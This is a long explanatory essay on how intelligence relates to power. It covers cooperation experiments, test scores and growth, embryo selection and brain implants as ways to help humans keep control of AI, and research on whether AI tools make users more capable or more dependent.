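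The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap came from small differences in how consistently players responded to a partner who had just cooperated, which added up over many rounds. When the experimenters made further rounds less likely, the gap disappeared. The more intelligent players were therefore cooperating when it benefited them, rather than simply being nicer.

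Nobody held authority over anyone else in these games, and the groups faced no rivals. The experiment shows how intelligence can increase what a group achieves, but a laboratory game among volunteers is weak evidence on whether the same mechanism explains differences between nations. Cooperation within a group can also harm outsiders, as in a cartel or a conquering army. In such cases, the group's greater power-to also brings power over other people.

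The best-known evidence about whole countries comes from pupils' test scores. In *Do better schools lead to more growth?* (2012), the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared 50 countries' average scores on international mathematics and science tests with their economic growth from 1960 to 2000. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, after allowing for initial income and years of schooling. Growing two points faster for 40 years makes a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise have been.

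The dispute is over whether skills caused the growth. Countries that grow quickly can afford better schools, and honest government or a culture that values education might improve both schools and growth. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule out such explanations in several ways, including a comparison of immigrants to the United States. Immigrants schooled in countries with high scores earned more than those schooled in countries with low scores, but this pattern did not hold for immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools. This suggests that the difference in earnings came more from what people learned at school than from their family or culture. However, the comparison shows an effect on individual earnings, and a nation's growth also depends on whether its economy gives skilled people productive work.

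In *A new global policy regime founded on invalid statistics?* (2017), Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye objected that the original comparison used scores and growth from largely the same years. The relationship was much weaker when they compared scores with growth in the years that followed. With only about 50 countries, a few fast-growing East Asian economies can also strongly affect the result. Better skills probably help countries grow, since they help individuals earn more and firms adopt new methods, but the two-point figure is too uncertain to treat as the size of the effect.

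### Did intelligence make humans dominant?

People often compare humans with other apes to argue that intelligence brings power. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with their forests. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and those who make this argument conclude that this modest biological difference in intelligence produced an enormous difference in power.

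In *Better without AI*, David Chapman objects that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of the hundreds of thousands of years they have existed. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, in which people copy useful practices from one another and sometimes improve them. The Industrial Revolution then increased human power again, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

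Chapman overstates how weak early humans were. Long before farming, people controlled fire, hunted animals much larger than themselves and settled continents that no other ape had reached. But his point about the last few thousand years is hard to deny, since a Roman engineer and a modern one would differ little in innate ability.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual humans are not especially good at surviving by their own wits, and that their advantage comes from a stock of knowledge that no single person could have invented. One of his cases is John Franklin's British expedition, which sailed for the Arctic in 1845. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men eventually died, in a region where Inuit families had lived for generations. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit, but they had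 not grown up learning how to hunt seals through the ice or sew warm enough clothes. The comparison is imperfect because 129 men need far more food than a small band does. Still, even very clever people would have struggled to work out how to survive there from scratch before they starved.

Experiments give this view some support. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of problems to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Adults would beat chimpanzees on all of these, but they have had years of learning from other people.

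One reply is that only a species able to learn could have accumulated culture. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build on one another's discoveries, and they do pass on simple techniques such as cracking nuts with stones, but they have never developed anything like a boat or a legal code. To learn from a demonstration, a person has to remember it, guess what the teacher is trying to do and judge whom to copy. Henrich largely agrees. He argues that culture and brains evolved together, because the more useful knowledge there was to learn, the greater the advantage of a brain that could learn it.

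The remaining disagreement is about how much power more intelligence would add. If human power came directly from individual reasoning, each increase in reasoning should bring more power. If people instead needed only a certain ability to learn from others to get culture started, and most of their power came from the knowledge that then accumulated, further increases in intelligence might matter less than how many people share ideas, how well they preserve them and what tools they already have. We cannot settle this from the human record alone, because it contains only one case of culture accumulating in this way. It is also unclear whether we can learn anything from that record about machines, which can copy knowledge far more easily than people can.

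### Absolute and positional gains

Greater intelligence can give a person both absolute and positional gains in power. An absolute gain lets someone do more regardless of what others can do. A cure for malaria, for example, is worth having even if everybody else has it. A positional gain is an advantage over other people, such as in an election or a court case, and it disappears if everyone improves equally. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord used this distinction in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper on whether opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from a bias towards the status quo. Greater height is largely a positional gain, whereas greater intelligence can also produce discoveries that benefit everyone.

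Greater ability can help people produce more without giving them more say over shared decisions, as an invented example shows. Ada and Ben farm in the same valley. Each harvests one sack of grain per point of ability, and the abler one wins the yearly vote to manage the irrigation channel. Ada has 100 points and Ben has 110, so Ben manages the water. A course then raises both of them by 20 points. Ada now harvests 120 sacks and Ben 130, but Ben still wins the vote, so Ada has no more say over the water than before.

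Something similar happened to the scores of Finnish conscripts. The army grades them on a nine-point scale that is supposed to average five, but Terviö describes how the average crept up to 5.87. In 1996 the army apparently reset the scale and the average fell to 5.17, although the men were still doing better on each part of the test. A conscript could now receive a lower grade than his older brother for the same number of correct answers. Whether the younger men were more intelligent or just better at tests, a grade that ranks people against one another could not have shown an improvement that they all shared.

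The Swedish studies have the same limitation. The Swedish parliament has 349 seats however able the candidates are, and a large company has one chief executive. If every man in Sweden became equally more intelligent, mostly the same men would probably hold these positions. The studies therefore show how ability helps people compete for power, but provide little evidence about how much a whole society would gain from having more of it. A society could also become far more capable without its least powerful members gaining any power relative to everyone else.

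Absolute gains may also take time. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more energy, as Vinding points out in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. People could then improve these machines, but he notes that most already operate at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency at most a couple of times. This is a good argument against expecting immediate results, but it is less convincing as a limit on what intelligence could eventually achieve, because many valuable discoveries have little to do with energy. Doctors can prevent most deaths from cholera with clean water, salt and sugar in the right proportions, and for most of history people lacked only the knowledge to do so.

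In the valley example, suppose only Ada takes the course. She now has 120 points to Ben's 110, so she wins the vote and takes over the irrigation channel. Ben's ability is unchanged, and at first he still harvests 110 sacks. But Ada can now send the water to her own fields, and if she does, his harvest will fall. Ben can therefore lose power-to without becoming less intelligent, because someone else became more intelligent and gained control of something he needs.

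## Could raising human intelligence keep people in control of AI?

Most proposals for controlling AI involve changing AI systems or slowing their development. A few researchers instead propose making people more intelligent before anyone builds a superintelligence. They hope that smarter people could solve the alignment problem, or at least understand AI systems well enough to oversee them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected cognitive enhancement to speed up all research, including research on AI, which would leave less time to solve the control problem. He still thought enhancement would probably help on balance. AI developers can make progress by trial and error, but people need to solve the control problem before they run the machine that could harm them. That takes foresight, which should benefit more from greater intelligence than trial and error does.

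Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go further. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to the race towards superintelligence. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* calls human enhancement the most promising next step they know of after a halt. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers could not reliably tell a real solution from a false one. They compare these researchers to alchemists who thought they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists usually recover from such mistakes, but nobody would recover from a misaligned superintelligence. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this to asking an AI to solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and nobody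 could check its answer. Enhanced people would still have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

The alchemists are an awkward example, though, because Isaac Newton was one of them. He spent decades on alchemy, but he lacked a century of other people's chemical experiments. If alignment is like chemistry in this respect, people somewhat smarter than Newton could still fool themselves until they had practised on real systems. Einstein is a better example because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, but even he took about eight years and published a wrong version first.

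Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, makes the broadest case for raising human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he argues that good outcomes are harder to achieve than harmful ones, as curing a patient takes a surgeon's knowledge while anyone with a knife can injure one. Extra ability should therefore help people attempting something difficult and good more than it helps people causing harm. He adds that if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on superhuman AI.

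His shortest argument uses Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He says this is not really a proof, and the first premise is doubtful, because less intelligent people would also build AI more slowly. MIRI was undecided in *New Paper* (2013), its announcement of a study of embryo selection. It noted that many people can work on AI capabilities in parallel, while safety research is harder to divide, so a large supply of new talent might speed up capabilities more than safety.

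### Drugs and training

The fastest methods have small effects. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil improved healthy adults' performance on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. That would equal two or three IQ points, and only while the drug lasted. Brain training improves the skills people practise but rarely improves others. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people trained on computer tasks for six weeks and got better at those tasks, but not at untrained ones, even similar ones. Schooling works better, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year raises IQ by one to five points.

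Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) dismisses drugs and brain training as "weaksauce". He wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. A trillion is several times the number of humans who have ever lived, so nobody knows what such a person would be like. IQ tests couldn't measure them, because the tests rank people against one another and there would be no one comparable.

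He estimates that editing genes in adult brains might raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best, because learning windows have closed and many cells would not receive the edits. Doctors also have no good way to deliver the edits, and the editing tools damage DNA. He therefore puts most of his hope in changing the genes of future children.

### How much can embryo selection do?

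In IVF, doctors usually create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. Laboratories can now read each embryo's genome and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents could then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and how well the score predicts IQ. Let R² be the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score explains. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted part of IQ has a variance of 15² × R². About half of that variance is between siblings, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(R²/2).

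Now let i(n) be the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of n embryos should beat the family average by:

**Expected gain = 15 × i(n) × √(R²/2)**

For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so with 100 embryos i(n) is 2.51 and the gain is only about 6 points. A better score helps more, but R² has to quadruple for the gain to double.

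*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested a model of this kind by simulating the embryos of real and randomly matched couples. The polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The average gain was about 3 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos and 2.5 when choosing from five, the typical number in an IVF cycle.

In practice, the gain could be smaller. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than the formula suggests, because some of their accuracy in the wider population comes from picking up people's ancestry or the kind of home their parents provided. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the team behind the Karavani study, points out that siblings share both, so neither can help parents choose between embryos. If only half of a score's 5% comes from the effect of a child's own genes,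 the gain from ten embryos falls from 3.7 points to 2.6. Selecting for health or height as well would reduce the IQ gain, and so would the failure of some embryos to lead to a birth.

Estimates of the possible gain still range widely, mostly because people assume different values of R². Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They calculated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos, but by the formula this requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, and no such score exists. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated an upper limit of 9 points for scores based on common variants, assuming these variants explain a third of the variation.

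The geneticist Sasha Gusev is less optimistic. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he bases his limit on a large study of siblings, which suggested that even a perfect polygenic score of this type would explain only 14% of the variance in IQ. Selecting from ten embryos would then add about 6 IQ points. He notes that a person's IQ score typically differs by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

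Companies began selling such predictions before researchers had settled the matter. In 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight both offered embryo reports that covered intelligence. According to a reader's comment in Aporia, an online magazine, Herasight's calculator showed a gain of about 7 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. A gain that large would require Herasight's score to explain about 18% of the variance in IQ, which is above Gusev's limit. Part of the difference may arise because genetic studies often use very short IQ tests, which are noisy and make genes look less predictive than they are.

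| Assumption | Share of variance explained (R²) | Expected gain, best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, close to recent published scores | 5% | 3.7 points |
| Limit suggested by Gusev | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Herasight's calculator, as reported in Aporia | 18% (worked back from the gain) | 7 points |
| Limit suggested by Gwern | 33% | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (worked back from the gain) | 11.5 points |

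These are all averages, and the result for any one child is much less certain. In an example from Karavani and colleagues, average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance that the child will be below average. The researchers also tested height scores, which are much more accurate than IQ scores, in 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

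Parents might value the few extra IQ points from embryo selection, but gains that small would not produce alignment researchers much more capable than today's. Even if every embryo were selected this way, the average person would gain about as much as from another year or two of school.

### Selecting over several generations

Larger gains would require repeated selection. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a method that Carl Shulman first proposed in 2009. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and start again. Several generations of selection could take a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds would produce a gain of at most 130 IQ points. The main obstacle is that scientists cannot yet make usable human eggs and sperm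 from stem cells.

Benson-Tilsen thinks gene editing, or selecting among chromosomes, could achieve something similar. He calculates that present scores would allow a gain of more than 50 points, but scientists would first have to learn to give the altered cells the chemical markings on DNA that an embryo needs for healthy development, which he considers the main bottleneck. Fifty points is less than half his target of seven standard deviations, or 105 points. The gain would shrink to about 35 points if, as in the earlier example, only half of what the score explained came from the child's own genes.

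Nobody has observed people with so many favourable variants at once, so adding up small effects may give the wrong answer at this scale. There may also be side effects. According to the Carmi Lab page, a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with a greater risk of anorexia and autism. The added risk might be negligible for a gain of three IQ points but substantial for a gain of 50.

### Brain implants and merging with AI

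Brain-computer interfaces could work on adults, so people would not have to wait a generation for the benefits. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to help people keep up with AI. He argues that they will fall behind unless they can join with it, and that the main obstacle is how slowly they type and talk to machines.

The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a more political argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Like Sparrow, he worries that people would become the pets of superintelligent machines. He argues that if people could exchange thoughts with AI quickly and continuously, they could take part in each step of a decision and would have less reason to hand the planning over to it.

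Trials of brain implants so far have tried to restore lost abilities rather than improve reasoning. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thought. Some of the electrode threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and engineers had to adjust the software to recover his performance. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people were in its trials. Other groups have decoded speech. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS could speak through an implant at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5% of the words correct. Healthy people speak at about 150 words a minute.

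Faster connections may not help much either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. For instance, someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, which amounts to 65 bits. The record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. Typing and speech have similar rates. Zheng and Meister expect a brain implant to hit the same limit, and suggest that Musk might as well use a telephone. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the figure leaves out the brain's rapid unconscious control of movement. Their criticism is fair if the figure is taken as a measure of the whole brain, but weaker if it is taken as a limit on deliberate thought, which someone overseeing an AI would mostly use.

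Communication speed may also matter less than whether the person understands the AI's plans. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of 1,024, and a general can command an army with a few words. Understanding the plans well enough to choose is harder. If the AI produces the options, predicts their effects and explains them, the person could approve each step without having much influence on the outcome. An implant could make this worse if it gave the AI a direct way to influence the person.

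Benson-Tilsen also objects that nobody knows how to program a computer to do something useful with the signals of a thinking brain. He sees more promise in connecting parts of one brain to each other, or connecting two people's brains, because neurons may learn to use the new links by themselves. This would probably take more than a million connections within one brain, though perhaps a hundredth as many between two. In his 2024 survey, he put existing implants at fewer than 10,000 connections, with electrodes that killed more neurons than they recorded.

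### Would enhancement come in time?

A child from an embryo selected today would be born in 2027. A reader commenting on *New cause area* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post about human intelligence amplification, estimates that such a child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The child would therefore start research in about 2050, with a gain of a few IQ points. If iterated selection took another ten years to develop, the first researchers it produced would start work around 2060.

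Forecasts for AI vary widely, but most are for earlier dates. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032, when a child born in 2027 would be five. A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gave a median date of 2050, using a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Even in 2050, the enhanced children would just be finishing their studies.

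Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody can rule out AGI taking much longer to arrive. If it is still 40 or 50 years away, enhancement arriving ten years sooner could considerably reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument for some research now, since a small chance of a long wait could justify a modest investment. But the argument doesn't apply if AGI arrives on the earlier dates.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that human enhancement is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot work alongside AI development, because even enhanced researchers would need years or decades without a race. Their strategy therefore depends on halting AI development for a generation or more, and people of ordinary intelligence would have to negotiate and enforce the halt. If those people succeed, they will have kept control of AI for decades without enhancement. Enhancement would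 then be one way to end the halt safely.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) that even a delay is a mistake, because it would also put off the solution to the control problem. He thinks that solution will come from progress in AI itself, just as longer-range batteries come from building batteries. He expected machines to become capable of acting in the world only gradually. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* but could not plan a trip to Christchurch. AI agents can now plan such a trip, so his reassurance depends on whether people have learned to control them in the meantime.

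### Would more intelligent people be safer?

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement would increase the risk of catastrophe by speeding up science. They reason that it is much easier to harm people than to help them on the same scale, since one person can kill many others but can seldom save as many. As science advances, more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, and only a few need to want one. They conclude that people urgently need moral enhancement, through education, drugs or genetics, and that faster scientific progress without it could do more harm than good.

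Suppose ten million people could make a dangerous virus and one in a million of them, or ten people, would release it. If enhancement tripled the number who could make the virus, 30 people would release it. Many more people would also be working on vaccines, but they would have to succeed every time.

The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied that holding back science would also hold back the discoveries needed for protection, including any method of moral enhancement. The philosopher John Harris argued that better reasoning is itself a moral improvement, since much cruelty depends on false beliefs and prejudice. But his argument barely applies to people who knowingly do harm.

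Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry as Persson and Savulescu but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks that because harm is easy, people can already do it without extra ability, whereas the good outcomes are still out of reach. Which view is right depends on what is stopping the people who would do harm. Poisoning someone doesn't take exceptional intelligence, so extra intelligence changes little there, but it could enable someone to make a new virus if skill is all they lack.

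The danger from AI may come mostly from people who mean well, a possibility Benson-Tilsen takes seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). He suggests that enhancing human intelligence would particularly speed up theoretical AI research, which depends on difficult ideas and is hard to regulate because it needs no large data centre. Greater intelligence would speed up regulation less, because regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and overcoming lobbyists. AI companies also have the money to recruit the most capable people, so the research could advance faster than the rules meant to control it.

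He still expects enhancement to reduce the danger overall, partly because more capable researchers would better understand what they were building. He also thinks others would find it harder to continue with a clear conscience if a large group of obviously brilliant people warned against the work. But many of the world's most capable AI researchers already know the arguments and continue anyway, which is some reason for doubt. Intelligent people can be as strongly motivated as anyone by money, rivalry and the belief that someone else would do the work if they didn't.

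### Who would get it?

Benson-Tilsen's case depends on enhancement being open to everyone. He expects a strong majority to restrain a dangerous minority, as societies usually do, but only if the majority gets the new abilities too. He regards a plan to enhance only trustworthy people as largely unworkable and ethically fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares are more willing to consider enhancing a small group of researchers, chosen for their visible altruism and working within a carefully designed institution. They admit it is reasonable to worry that such a group might seize power.

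Access to current embryo screening and its benefits would be uneven. IVF is expensive and physically demanding, and older women produce fewer embryos to choose from. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry, because most of the genetic data comes from Europeans. Free treatment would not fix this unless researchers also collected better data. Professional societies have warned that this screening is not ready for clinics, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. The screening is nevertheless sold in some countries.

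Unequal access would matter little for a gain of three IQ points, since siblings usually differ by much more. For a gain of 50 points, it could create a class of people with a large advantage in every election, negotiation and company that they could pass on to their children. They might use their abilities to keep AI under human control, but everyone else would then depend on their goodwill and could find them as hard to remove from power as a friendly AI.

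## Do AI tools make their users more capable or more dependent?

Cognitive enhancement may be decades away, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI tools. How such a tool affects a person's power depends on what they can do with it, what they can still do without it, and whether they still choose their own goals and make their own judgements.

One tool can affect each of these differently. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to his landlord about a broken boiler. The letter may be better than one he could have written himself. After a year of relying on the chatbot, he may have become worse at writing letters himself. The letter may also threaten legal action, even though he would have preferred to stay on good terms with his landlord if he had thought about it. Most studies measure only one of these effects, but people often treat the result as if it covered all three.

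### Performance with the tool

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that sells business software. The agents got an AI assistant at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. During chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. With its help, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled agents resolved 30% more, and assisted agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

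The weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones, which suggests that the assistant was passing on the best agents' methods. But the top agents increasingly followed its suggestions too, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions of the assistant may have fewer original solutions to learn from as a result. The gains may not carry over to every call centre. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI could improve agents' interactions with customers without resolving more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents.

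Results for programmers have varied more. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

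Newer tools probably help more, but METR has struggled to measure by how much. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers were 18% faster with AI and 47 new recruits were 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some developers off.

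*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. To account for other possible causes, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

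The size of this effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI, and because other statistical methods gave smaller estimates. The company was also unusually favourable to AI use, as it didn't limit what developers could spend on it. AI raised output by 44% in code collections that the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference helps to explain METR's first result, because the developers in that trial were working on large, mature projects that they already knew well.

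### More code, but not as many more products

Developers can write far more code with AI tools without a similar increase in useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

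Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that still has to follow the coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Suppose that finished output Y depends equally on the amount of code X and the amount of human work H:

**Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

Here σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises Y to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten instead raises Y to 1.26. More code than that adds almost nothing until people do more of the other work, or AI does it for them.

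The company that He and colleagues studied took the second route. It got the output it wanted, but its staff examined less of what they were responsible for. Each reviewer faced twice as many pull requests, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the changes. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This measure would miss slower damage, however, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

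The amount of code people produce is a poor measure of how much more they can achieve. The AI developer Anthropic has reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, even after allowing for their other work. But he assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with him.

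### Which skills become more valuable?

Steve Jobs liked to call the computer a bicycle for the mind. According to *Deconstructing analogy* (2013), he had read an article comparing how much energy animals use to travel a kilometre. Humans on foot were inefficient, but a human on a bicycle used less energy than any other animal. Such tools still need skilled users, and in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb ask which of the user's skills matter more once everyone has the tool.

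In this model, people repeatedly improve how they do a task, using three abilities. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be started or improved. Payoff judgement is the ability to tell which action is best in the circumstances. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out that action. A café owner uses opportunity judgement when she notices that long queues are driving customers away, payoff judgement when she chooses online ordering over hiring another barista, and implementation skill when she builds the ordering page.

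Cognitive tools substitute for implementation skill, so being good at building web pages matters less once anyone can ask an AI to build one. Opportunity judgement always complements the tools, because a good idea is worth more when it is easier to act on. Payoff judgement, the ability to choose well, becomes more valuable if the tool only builds what the café owner asks for, but she needs it less if the tool also gives good advice on what to build.

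The effect on inequality therefore depends on which abilities people differ in. Suppose Carla notices 20 worthwhile improvements to her café each year and Dan notices 10 to his. Both can carry out half of them, so Carla makes 10 improvements and Dan makes 5. If a tool lets them carry out 90%, Carla makes 18 and Dan 9, and the gap grows from 5 to 9. Now suppose instead that both notice 20, but Carla can carry out 80% of them and Dan only 40%, so Carla makes 16 and Dan 8. The same tool brings both to 18 and closes the gap.

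This could explain why AI narrowed differences in customer support, where agents rarely have to look for problems because customers bring them. Programmers have more say in what they work on. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues traced AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones made the productivity gains, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. But Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, and He and colleagues found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. The model can fit all of these results after the fact, so to test it, researchers would have to measure people's judgement before giving them the tool.

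Even where AI narrows the performance gap between workers, they may not gain much power. If AI makes novices better at their jobs, an employer can hire more of them or replace them with AI.

### Working without the tool

Some tools leave people better at a task than they were before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the customer-support assistant broke down, agents still resolved more problems than they had before they started using it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely had improved the most, so relying on the assistant seems to have taught them something. They had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, and they saw how the customer reacted.

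Students who can ask AI for the answer may learn less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics with only their notes and textbook, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version of it. They then took an exam without help. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with only their books but 17% worse in the exam, though they did not think they had learned less.

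The tutoring version limited the harm. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and it was set up to give hints instead of answers. Pupils who used it did 127% better in practice than those without AI, but only about as well in the exam. The experiment covered only a few lessons, and the ordinary chatbot got about half the problems wrong, so better models and longer use might have different effects.

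Experts may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these procedures. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% among patients they examined without AI. The researchers suggest that the doctors had got used to the AI's prompts and become less attentive without them.

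The study was observational, so the fall could have had other causes, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload. This doubt is supported by the results with AI: after it arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before. Either the doctors' own searching had got so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or something else had changed at the clinics. A randomised trial could help settle this by giving AI to some doctors but not others, then testing them all without it.

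The developers in METR's experiment showed a different kind of dependence, a reluctance to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. This reluctance doesn't mean the developers had lost any skill, which the experiment did not test. But someone who is unwilling to work without a tool gets less practice doing so, and may find it harder to stop using the tool if its price rises or they no longer trust it.

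### When is relying on a tool not a loss?

People have worried about becoming dependent on tools since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but few people would give up writing for a better memory. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that tools have always been part of human thinking, and that what matters is how well the person and the tool work together.

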